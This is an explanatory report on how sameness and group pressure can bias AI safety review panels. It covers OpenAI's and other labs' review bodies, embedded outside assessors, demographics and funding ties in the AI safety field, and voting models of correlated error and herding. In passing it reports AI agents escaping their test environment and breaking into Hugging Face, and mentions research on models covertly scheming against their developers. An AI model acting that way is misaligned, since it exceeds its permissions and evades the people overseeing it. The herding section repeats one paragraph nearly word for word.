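# Reducing homogeneity and conformity bias in AI safety review panels

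## What are AI safety review panels, and which biases are at issue?

An AI safety review panel is a small group of experts that assesses an AI model, or the safety argument for it, before the developer releases it. Some panels are internal to the company, some belong to its board, and some are external. Their work matters most for frontier models, the most capable models of their time, because these might help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks on a large scale, or might act against their developer's intentions.

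By the time a panel starts work, engineers have finished a model and test results are available. The results might include the share of laboratory troubleshooting questions the model answered and how many hours testers needed to get past its safeguards. The panel's few members still have to judge whether the tests were any good, whether the safeguards would hold against a determined user, and how much of the remaining risk the company may accept.

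A panel can reach the wrong judgment because its members are too alike or because they defer to one another. Researchers have run almost no controlled studies of AI safety review panels, so most of the evidence on both problems comes from drug advisory committees, laboratory experiments on groups, research on teams and studies of bias in professional decisions.

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design of a board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it has. The biases arise from membership and decision-making, and the bodies that exist in late 2026 differ a good deal on both.

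### Panels inside the company

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published fairly detailed rules in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). An internal group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), reviews models for three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

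Every covered model first goes through automated tests, for which staff have set in advance the scores that would suggest a dangerous level of capability. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the SAG. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, such as expert attacks on the model, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. A model over the threshold also gets a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could come about, matches safeguards to each, and estimates the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose others. It is supposed to keep its demands as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

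The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision and can do so without the SAG, which has no power to "filibuster". The same leadership appoints the members and the chair for renewable one-year terms. The framework promises "a diversity of perspectives" but has no rule about members' backgrounds. It also sets no voting procedure or speaking order; where the group needs a final decision, the chair makes it. The SAG may consult independent experts but is not required to.

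For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results in each category and its reasons for releasing the model, redacted where it thinks necessary. It keeps an internal record of the SAG's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation. The framework contains no promise that outsiders will see it.

OpenAI began rewriting the framework in the summer of 2026, after one of its Astra models came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which did the assessments, in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The newer documents describe the SAG's role more loosely. Under OpenAI's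 *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, staff must justify in writing why a model's risks are acceptable, and the SAG's recommendations inform that justification "as available and appropriate". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release, and adds that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG received the Capabilities Report for every covered model. The change may be only in wording.

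Anthropic has relied on two officers rather than a group like OpenAI's. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided on a release after collecting comments from inside and outside the company. They then shared the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. The company published key information from the evaluations, without sensitive details. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework left the judgement to Google's governance councils, among them an AGI Safety Council. If a model had reached one of the framework's critical capability levels, a council had to find its safety case adequate before general release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The council therefore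 decided rather than advised, but its members came from inside Google and the framework set out no rules for choosing them.

Other developers have similar documents, though not necessarily similar bodies. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them on 65 weighted criteria under four headings, one of which was risk governance. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous behaviour, compared such policies and listed accountability among their shared elements. It defines accountability as an intention to set up internal and external oversight, which can lead to very different panels.

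### Board committees

A company's directors can overrule its managers, so a board committee has power that an advisory group lacks. OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, and OpenAI (2025) described its job as overseeing major model releases. In September 2024 the committee became independent, led by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee and the full board had authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The other members at that point were Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can demand reports and review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions.

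The SSC belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company and holds a large stake in it. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026), which has criticised OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, describes safety and security decisions as the narrow domain in which the nonprofit kept total control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the restructuring for a year and obtained commitments on those decisions.

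In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported a seat on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but according to the Foundation's notice, Christiano is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates frontier models, and will take no part there in OpenAI matters or model evaluations. The Foundation presents the new director as an independent voice, ready to challenge prevailing assumptions. Christiano also led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Christiano could therefore be classed as an insider based on past employers or an outsider based on present opinions,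 and the same difficulty arises in measuring how alike a panel's members are.

The Preparedness Framework places no duty on the committee to publish anything about a particular release.

### Outside reviewers

Outside review takes several forms. In most of them, a company lets other people test its model but makes the final decision itself. Government institutes such as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute evaluate models with their own staff, and private laboratories evaluate them by agreement with the developer. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of how long the model could work on its own, whether it would scheme or deceive, and how well it could plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. Audits in the stricter sense, where an independent body uses confidential material to check a company's claims against a standard, remain rare. Under the European Union's code of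 practice for general-purpose AI, however, signatories are expected to bring in qualified independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions.

Since November 2026, embedded assessors, who work temporarily inside the company, have also carried out reviews. This followed an accident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, spending six days on site in all. Because there was so much material, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge.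 That month OpenAI also published the areas it wanted assessors to test and the principles they should follow, one of which gives OpenAI time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected the terms, and they vary a lot between the four:

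- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice, and will publish two reports.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training in which a model learns from rewards). It sets its own priorities within the agreed scope.
- Transluce has about six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
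- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

None of the four advises on releases as the SAG does, and none can stop a release. Their material is still relevant to release decisions, since OpenAI describes the first assessments as a complement to its own safety cases.

Critics have objected most to the limits on whom assessors may talk to. OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessor's team and can choose which staff the team speaks to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained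 in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, who she said "tell you what you're missing," and that nobody can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

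Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to attest. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, all closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They may be right about the incentives, but the first reports will be better evidence of whether OpenAI hides things than the contract terms.

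The approval rule matters more for bias than the dispute over Slack, because a company that approves the individual members of an outside team has some influence over how closely that team resembles its own staff, even if it never uses that influence.

### Four biases

This section distinguishes four terms, using the example of seven reviewers who have a file on whether a new model would help an amateur produce a dangerous virus.

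Homogeneity is similarity among a panel's members in training, employer, social circle, beliefs or demographic background. If all seven members trained in machine learning and none has worked in a laboratory, they can check the statistics of the tests thoroughly and still not notice that the questions skip the step at which amateurs usually fail. This can happen even when every member reasons well, because homogeneity is a property of the group rather than a bias in any individual. It becomes a problem when it leads several members to the same mistake.

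Similarity bias means judging people, or their work and arguments, more favourably because they resemble oneself. For example, a reviewer might read two memos that make equally good cases about the virus tests. The reviewer finds the first memo rigorous because its author has the same doctoral training and style of reasoning, but finds the second vague because it uses the vocabulary of public health.

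In-group preference means favouring members of one's own group, such as a company, discipline or movement. For example, a reviewer employed by the developer might accept a colleague's evidence that the safeguards work, but ask an outside assessor to repeat an equally good experiment that suggested they don't. The two biases often occur together, since colleagues tend to have things in common, but a lawyer may side with the company's engineers out of loyalty while having almost nothing in common with them.

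Conformity means changing a stated judgement to match the group, whether to avoid standing out or because the others seem better informed. For example, one of the panel's seven reviewers comes to the meeting with a note that the safeguard tests were too short. Three colleagues speak first and say they are satisfied, so the reviewer reports no objections. The reviewer may have wanted to avoid a scene, or may have concluded that three more experienced people had probably already considered the problem. Deferring for the second reason can be reasonable for the individual, but the panel still never hears about the short tests. If a colleague had explained why a longer test would add nothing and convinced the reviewer, that would be legitimate persuasion rather than conformity.

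Homogeneity is a lack of variety among a panel's members, while conformity is their tendency to go along with one another, so the two may need different remedies. At OpenAI, the leadership that appoints the SAG controls how varied its members are. Conformity depends on how the chair runs the discussion, which the published rules don't cover. Adding a virologist to the seven reviewers would supply the missing knowledge, but the panel would still lose it if the virologist spoke last and went along with the rest. Secret ballots would protect the reviewer with the note, but they wouldn't help the panel catch the missing laboratory step, because seven people who all overlooked it would vote the same way in private.

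Similarity bias and in-group preference fall between individual and group biases. Each operates in one person's judgement, but whether it can have an effect depends on who wrote the file and who else is on the panel. A company might try to reduce them by changing the panel's membership, removing authors' names from the memos, or training reviewers to notice these biases in themselves.

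## How alike are the people who review AI models?

Nobody appears to have published a study of who sits on the panels that review AI models before release, or compared members' training, past employers, funders or opinions across companies, though a few rosters are public, such as that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The existing evidence covers the wider field of AI safety, where companies and outside assessors find many of their reviewers. A panel that recruits from a homogeneous field will probably be homogeneous too, although a company can look elsewhere, as OpenAI did when it put a retired general and a former general counsel on its committee.

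Reviewers can be similar in discipline, employer or funder, beliefs, and demographic background, but similarity in one respect does not guarantee similarity in another. Two engineers of different sex and nationality may have trained in the same laboratory and make the same assumptions about a test, while two people funded by the same foundation may disagree about almost everything. Discipline and funding are the best documented, through published papers and announced grants. For beliefs and demographic background, researchers have had to rely on interviews and surveys of volunteers, mostly from before 2025.

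### Discipline

The most detailed figures come from Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a study of who writes papers with whom, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. It compares two research communities. It uses "safety researchers" for people who study the control of very capable systems, deception by models and threats to humanity's survival, and "ethics researchers" for people who study harms that already occur, such as biased decisions.

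The pair started from 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored each paper by how many of its matching keywords were safety keywords. By this measure, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, and only 609 mixed the two. They scored authors the same way and drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

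In that network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. If two groups of similar size mixed at random, only about half of their collaborations would stay within a group. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics researchers. These three percentages agree exactly if the count covers only links among people labelled safety or ethics. That would mean the count left out the mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network, or assigned each of them to a side. The 83.1% may therefore overstate how separate the field as a whole is.

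Roytburg and Miller also claim in their abstract that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the communities. Their detailed results give a similar share for authors instead of papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors that join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people hold together almost any network of co-authors, so this result is little evidence about safety and ethics in particular. Their test of distance is more informative. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, against 21.5% with shuffled labels, which is a real but modest gap.

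The study leaves out preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much safety work appears, so it probably undercounts the people companies would put on a panel. It also measures only one disciplinary boundary. Nobody has counted the biologists, though a panel may need them at least as much as ethicists.

Researchers who publish in separate circles can still share concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety laboratories and researchers. The ethics papers dealt mostly with injustice and tangible harm, and the safety papers with risks that more capable systems might pose. Both groups of researchers worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. An ethics researcher on a release panel might therefore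 ask many of the same questions about the quality of a test as a safety researcher, and a few others about who would bear the harm.

In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. More than 55% agreed to some extent that alignment should be more multidisciplinary, although they expected their colleagues to be lukewarm about it.

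### Demographic background

The same survey provides the most complete demographic data on the field, but it is already out of date. AE Studio, the company that ran it, published the results in May 2024. The sample was 84% male and mostly under 30. About 55% of respondents called themselves politically progressive to some extent, and four people called themselves conservative. The write-up also gives a ratio of nine men to one woman, which is consistent with the 84% only if roughly 7% of respondents gave another answer.

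AE Studio recruited nearly all its respondents through a post on LessWrong, a web forum popular with alignment researchers, and promised to donate $40 to AI safety organisations for each respondent. People who avoid the forum had little chance of taking part. But the sample included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, and 18% of respondents said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, so the survey reached some of the people who might sit on a panel.

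Newer figures describe groups related to review panels. HR Brew's *Women hold just 1 in 4 AI roles, LinkedIn finds* reports that, across 27 countries, women took 26% of new AI roles in 2025, compared with about half of other jobs, and held 13% of executive posts at AI companies. The executive figure may be the closer guide to internal panels, since OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders, but it covers all kinds of AI companies, few of which build frontier models.

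At the entry level, MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 new safety researchers with mentors in each cohort, has tracked the gender and race of its applicants since its seventh cohort. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* examines whether the centralised, partly blinded selection process introduced for summer 2026 changed who got in. Any change would take years to affect release panels, because they tend to need experienced people.

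Demographic similarity among reviewers is more likely to affect a panel's verdict if people of different backgrounds see the risks differently. Berg and colleagues report that men and women in their sample disagreed noticeably on basic questions, including whether alignment research requires an engineering background. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports similar differences between groups in an older survey of machine learning researchers, from the summer of 2022. Respondents with five years' experience or less saw greater risk from advanced AI than more experienced researchers did, and those with undergraduate degrees from North America thought a very bad outcome more likely than those who had studied in Europe or Asia. Most respondents did not work on safety, and the analysis did not separate the effect of education from that of age or employer.

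### Employers and funders

Shared employers and funders are easier to trace because organisations publish staff lists and grants. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that most nonprofits in AI safety depend on donors with strong ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and came to treat AI as one of its main concerns. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

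METR, one of the four assessors now working inside OpenAI, shows how these ties reach model reviews. Its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and other organisations in the effective altruism network. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Christiano now works at CAISI, a government testing body, and sits on the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. His recusal at CAISI deals with the formal conflict of interest, but people who have worked together for years are still likely to find one another's reasoning familiar.

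Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled such conflicts in good faith, and the article doesn't show that a tie changed a verdict. The ties would matter most where a reviewer had something to lose. In interviews that FAR AI, a research nonprofit, published as *Big Picture AI Safety*, three of 17 safety experts complained that the field was too close to the leading companies. They argued that researchers at those companies may want their employer to succeed, and contracts can limit what people say about a former employer, sometimes for life.

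AI safety is no longer a field with a single donor, as it was in the late 2010s. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 events in the field up to June 2026, shows government money overtaking philanthropy around 2023. The grants it itemises for 2024 to mid-2026 total about $335 million, mostly from governments and other new funders. The UK's AI Security Institute alone accounts for $159 million across the whole period. Investors have also put some $268 million into safety start-ups. The field gained a record 24 new organisations in 2024, including Goodfire and Transluce, which are also assessing OpenAI. By its own account, the dataset covers recent years far more thoroughly than early ones, so some of the growth reflects better record-keeping. More funders also do not guarantee more independent reviewers, because a new institute may hire from the same few organisations as the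 old ones.

### The dispute over the UN panel

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has had trouble showing that it is independent, even though its forty expert members come from many disciplines and regions. Member states appointed them from a shortlist drawn up by the Secretary-General. The panel writes scientific reports to inform governments and does not review models before release, so it is relevant here only as a documented example of a dispute over independence that a release panel could also face.

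In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised omissions in the report, which came out that summer. The report names the panel's funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. The panel did not publish declarations of its members' individual interests, whereas the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations. Tucker and colleagues also found that the report's emphasis on catastrophic risk matched the research agendas of some of the most prominent members, and that readers could not tell whether this was a considered judgement or a result of who had been invited.

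The critics stress that none of this is evidence of capture and that they do not doubt the members' integrity. One of them, Dignum, had served on the earlier UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. The dispute sharpened in September, when Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties give readers a reason to ask how a member reached a conclusion, but they cannot show that the conclusion is wrong.

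The panel's handling of disagreement may be the more serious problem. Its mandate is to document where scientists agree and disagree. According to Tucker and colleagues, the report instead presents a smoothed consensus, with a note that no member endorses every point. A government reading it cannot learn which experts dissented or why. A release panel that sends a chief executive one agreed recommendation could lose the same information, even if its members are independent.

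### Belief

Shared beliefs are harder to measure than shared funders, but they may matter more, since reviewers who expect AI to go wrong in the same ways will tend to look for problems in the same places. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), the standard account of the field's beliefs, argues that several overlapping communities have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with common values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. The community's founding ideas are effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, the view that the far future deserves great moral weight.

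Ahmed and colleagues looked at four areas in which the community shapes its members: web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They begin with an imagined student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and keeps reading safety papers on the same forums after work. If a company hired ten such people, they would have attended different universities but read much the same material. Ahmed and colleagues also describe how the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, spread the community's ideas with large grants in 2022 before the exchange went bankrupt.

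Ahmed and colleagues' account is also historical. It describes practices and does not measure how many safety researchers hold longtermist views. Later critics have largely repeated this account. *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes a dynamic but insular community with shared methods and overlapping funders. It adds that companies designed their published safety frameworks internally, without public deliberation, which bears more closely on release decisions.

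Some insiders agree with much of this. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, held between March 2023 and February 2024, eight of the 17 experts said the field was too insular when asked about its mistakes. Two of them said that safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss people who work on AI ethics, two wanted more contact with universities, and two complained that computer scientists and mathematicians did not value other disciplines. Gillian Hadfield, for example, argued that many safety researchers misunderstand human values because they do not consult social scientists, who think norms arise from interactions between people and are not a fixed list.

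Four experts cited too little independent thought as a problem. Alex Turner was concerned about "hero worship" of a few leading thinkers, and Ole Jorgensen suspected that many people defer to others without realising it. Jamie Bernardi pointed out that the field now has a strong influence on government policy, which makes it more worrying if the whole field relies on a few people's judgement.

The interviewer chose people partly for variety of opinion and partly because they were easy to reach, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations, was available. Not every topic came up in every conversation, so the nine who did not mention insularity may or may not have disagreed. The interviewer also thought the field seemed more divided on big questions than outsiders would guess. For instance, seven experts at least partly accepted the standard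 story in which a misaligned AI takes control, while two rejected it.

Berg and colleagues found that the field's own members also misjudge its opinions. Most respondents did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but they believed that most of their colleagues did. They also thought that the community saw safety research and work on making AI more capable as incompatible, though most respondents disagreed with that view. People may therefore hold more varied opinions than they express. If so, a panel would benefit from having members write down their views privately, and would lose some of that variety if members tried to guess what the others thought before speaking.

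### Does the likeness do harm?

Critics worry that people in the field are so alike that they will make the same mistakes. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who see a precedent in the study of ape language. Fifty years ago, scientists who wanted to show that apes could use language read too much into what the animals did. The group fears the same could happen in research on "scheming", where an AI model secretly pursues its own goals. Many papers on the subject come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already believed that very powerful AI was close, and people who expect rogue behaviour may be inclined to see it. The group takes scheming seriously and wants stricter evidence for it.

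In a release review, this bias would at least make the panel too cautious, but similarity among reviewers can also make a panel too lenient. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings) misguided, and blamed it on Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. If he is right, a panel trained in that tradition might put too much trust in an interpretability result that seems to show a model is safe. His criticism comes from within the safety field, which is slight evidence that people in it don't all think alike.

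People who defend the field's closeness mostly argue that there are few qualified people and little time. Safety researchers worked almost alone for about a decade, and a small pool of qualified people will inevitably know one another. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone familiar than to check a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time at the frontier of AI. A release panel works under the same time pressure, and a reviewer who needs weeks to learn what a capability evaluation measures may be of little use. This is a good argument against filling a panel with newcomers, but a weaker one for excluding outsiders entirely, because a company can train one or two specialists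 from other fields well before the next model is ready.

Agreement can also come from the evidence. If testers broke a safeguard in twenty minutes and every reviewer therefore concludes that it fails, the reviewers' similar backgrounds don't matter. Outsiders given the same material should then reach the same conclusion, but AI safety has few routine ways to check whether they would. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With ten papers and a single coder, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations, so the researchers were candid about the weaknesses they could see themselves.

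## How do likeness and group pressure lead a panel to a wrong verdict?

A panel of five does better than a single reviewer only if its members catch one another's mistakes. They may fail to because they all make the same mistake, because later voters copy earlier ones, because a member with doubts does not want to stand out, or because a member does not share a fact that only they know. A preference for colleagues over outsiders can make any of these problems worse.

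### Correlated errors

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority is more reliable than a single voter if each voter is right more often than not and the voters make their mistakes independently. Suppose five reviewers must say whether a model is safe to release, and each answers such questions correctly 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 83.7% of the time, which is the sum of the chances that exactly three (30.9%), four (36.0%) or five (16.8%) of them are right.

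Now suppose the five are so alike that they all share one judgement half the time and judge independently the other half. When they share a judgement, the panel is right 70% of the time, the same as one reviewer. When they judge independently, it is right 83.7% of the time, so overall it is right 76.8% of the time. Three independent reviewers would do slightly better, at 78.4%. Recruiting more people of the same kind wouldn't help much. Even a panel of a thousand would be right only about 85% of the time, because they would all share one judgement in half the cases.

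Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of independent reviewers:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of reviewers and r is the correlation between any two reviewers' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. In the example r is 0.5, so the five reviewers are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent ones. The formula comes from averaging risk scores. If reviewers err independently, the variance of their average score (a measure of how far it tends to stray) is the variance of one score divided by n. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, because shared errors don't cancel. The effective number of reviewers never exceeds 1/r, which here is two, however large the panel is. The formula is only a rough guide when reviewers vote instead of averaging scores.

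Suppose a panel is reviewing a model for release. Testers asked it biology questions without letting it search the web, and it scored badly. Five reviewers who learned to read test scores in the same kind of machine learning laboratory may take that score as the most the model can do and approve the release. Someone who has spent years investigating how criminals combine ordinary tools might ask for a second test with web search on. But if the report doesn't mention that search was off, the investigator will probably make the same mistake. Reviewers' errors can therefore be correlated because they think alike or because they all depend on the same document, and a more varied panel helps only with the first cause.

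The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. Nobody seems to have measured r for release reviewers, and measuring it would be hard because it requires many cases in which the right verdict later became clear.

### Herding

Reviewers who start with independent opinions can still lose that independence while they vote. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) shows how, using the example of two neighbouring restaurants. A hundred people arrive one after another, each with an equally reliable private tip about which restaurant is better. Everyone also knows that, before any tips are considered, restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person infers the first person's tip, which cancels out her own, so she relies on the 51% odds and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever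 her tip was, so her choice gives the third person no new information, and he faces the same decision she did. Everyone ends up at A, even though the tips taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

The second person can infer the first person's tip, which cancels out their own tip for B, so they go by the general odds and also choose A. The second person would have chosen A with either tip, so the third learns nothing from that choice and reasons in the same way. All one hundred choose A, although the tips together make it almost certain that B is better. Each person has acted sensibly, but anyone who ignores their own tip deprives everyone behind them of that information. Banerjee calls this effect a "herd externality".

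If the five reviewers vote in turn, they can fall into what economists call an information cascade, in which people stop using their own information. Suppose a model is equally likely beforehand to be safe or unsafe, each reviewer's private assessment is right 70% of the time, and a reviewer who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own assessment.

The first reviewer votes according to their own assessment. So does the second, because a contrary assessment only balances the first vote. If both vote for release, the third reviewer knows of two assessments in favour and votes for release even if their own is against. The fourth and fifth reviewers know that the third vote carries no information, so they also follow the first two. If the first two votes differ, they cancel out and the third reviewer votes according to their own assessment. If the third and fourth votes then agree,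 the fifth reviewer follows them.

The first two reviewers are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. In the other 42% of cases the next pair is in the same position, and if that pair splits too, the fifth reviewer decides alone. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.49 + 0.42 × (0.49 + 0.42 × 0.7), which is 81.9%. That is barely worse than the 83.7% for independent votes, but unanimous verdicts become much less reliable:

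| Panel of five, each member right 70% of the time | Majority is right | Vote is unanimous | A unanimous verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members judge and vote independently | 83.7% | 17% | 1.4% |
| Members share one judgement half the time | 76.8% | 59% | 25.8% |
| Members vote in turn and hear earlier votes | 81.9% | 58% | 15.5% |

When five members vote independently, a unanimous verdict is rare and almost always right. When they vote in turn, unanimous verdicts occur more than half the time and are wrong about once in six or seven. Two independent reviewers who agree have the same error rate, because only two of the five votes contained any information. A chief executive who reads in the minutes that five experts were unanimous can't tell whether they voted independently, and may be most confident in one of the least reliable verdicts.

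The results depend heavily on what people do when the evidence is evenly balanced. Banerjee assumed that they follow their own information, which minimizes herding. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of three decades of work, presents a version in which they toss a coin instead. The second reviewer may then agree with the first only because of the toss, but the third still has good reason to follow them. For the panel of five, the coin toss reduces the share of correct majorities to 75.1% and raises the share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong to 24.7%.

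Bikhchandani and colleagues also show why a cascade can collapse. People in it are close to indifferent between the two choices, so a small piece of new information can change what they do. Suppose the third reviewer got the model past its safeguards twice, but votes for release because the first two did. If the third reviewer described those attempts, the fourth would know of two assessments in favour and one against. If they also had doubts of their own, they would have a reason to vote against release. In the cascade model, people who can see their predecessors' evidence as well as their choices eventually settle on the right answer. Panels usually discuss a case before voting, so the figures for voting in turn probably exaggerate the danger where members give full reasons, and are more accurate where members vote in turn with little discussion.

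Some people behave roughly as the theory predicts. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a field experiment in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own information. They also cite a study of patients who turned down good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so. In these cases, following others could be a reasonable response to limited information and didn't require any fear of disagreeing. Researchers have looked for the same pattern among drug advisers.

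### Social pressure

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would deny something they could plainly see. He showed a group a line and asked which of three others had the same length. Only one member of the group was a real participant, and the rest were working for Asch. In 12 of the 18 rounds in the main series, the others all gave the same wrong answer, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. In those 12 rounds, 37% of the participants' answers matched the group's wrong answer. People who did the task without this pressure made almost no mistakes.

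Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 experiments that used Asch's task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. On average, participants conformed in 29% of the rounds in which the group was wrong, with averages for individual experiments ranging from 0% to 60%. Strict replications of Asch's main study averaged 25%. Conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s, and it was higher in countries that value the group more than the individual. Most participants were students among strangers, but the few other samples did not conform noticeably more or less.

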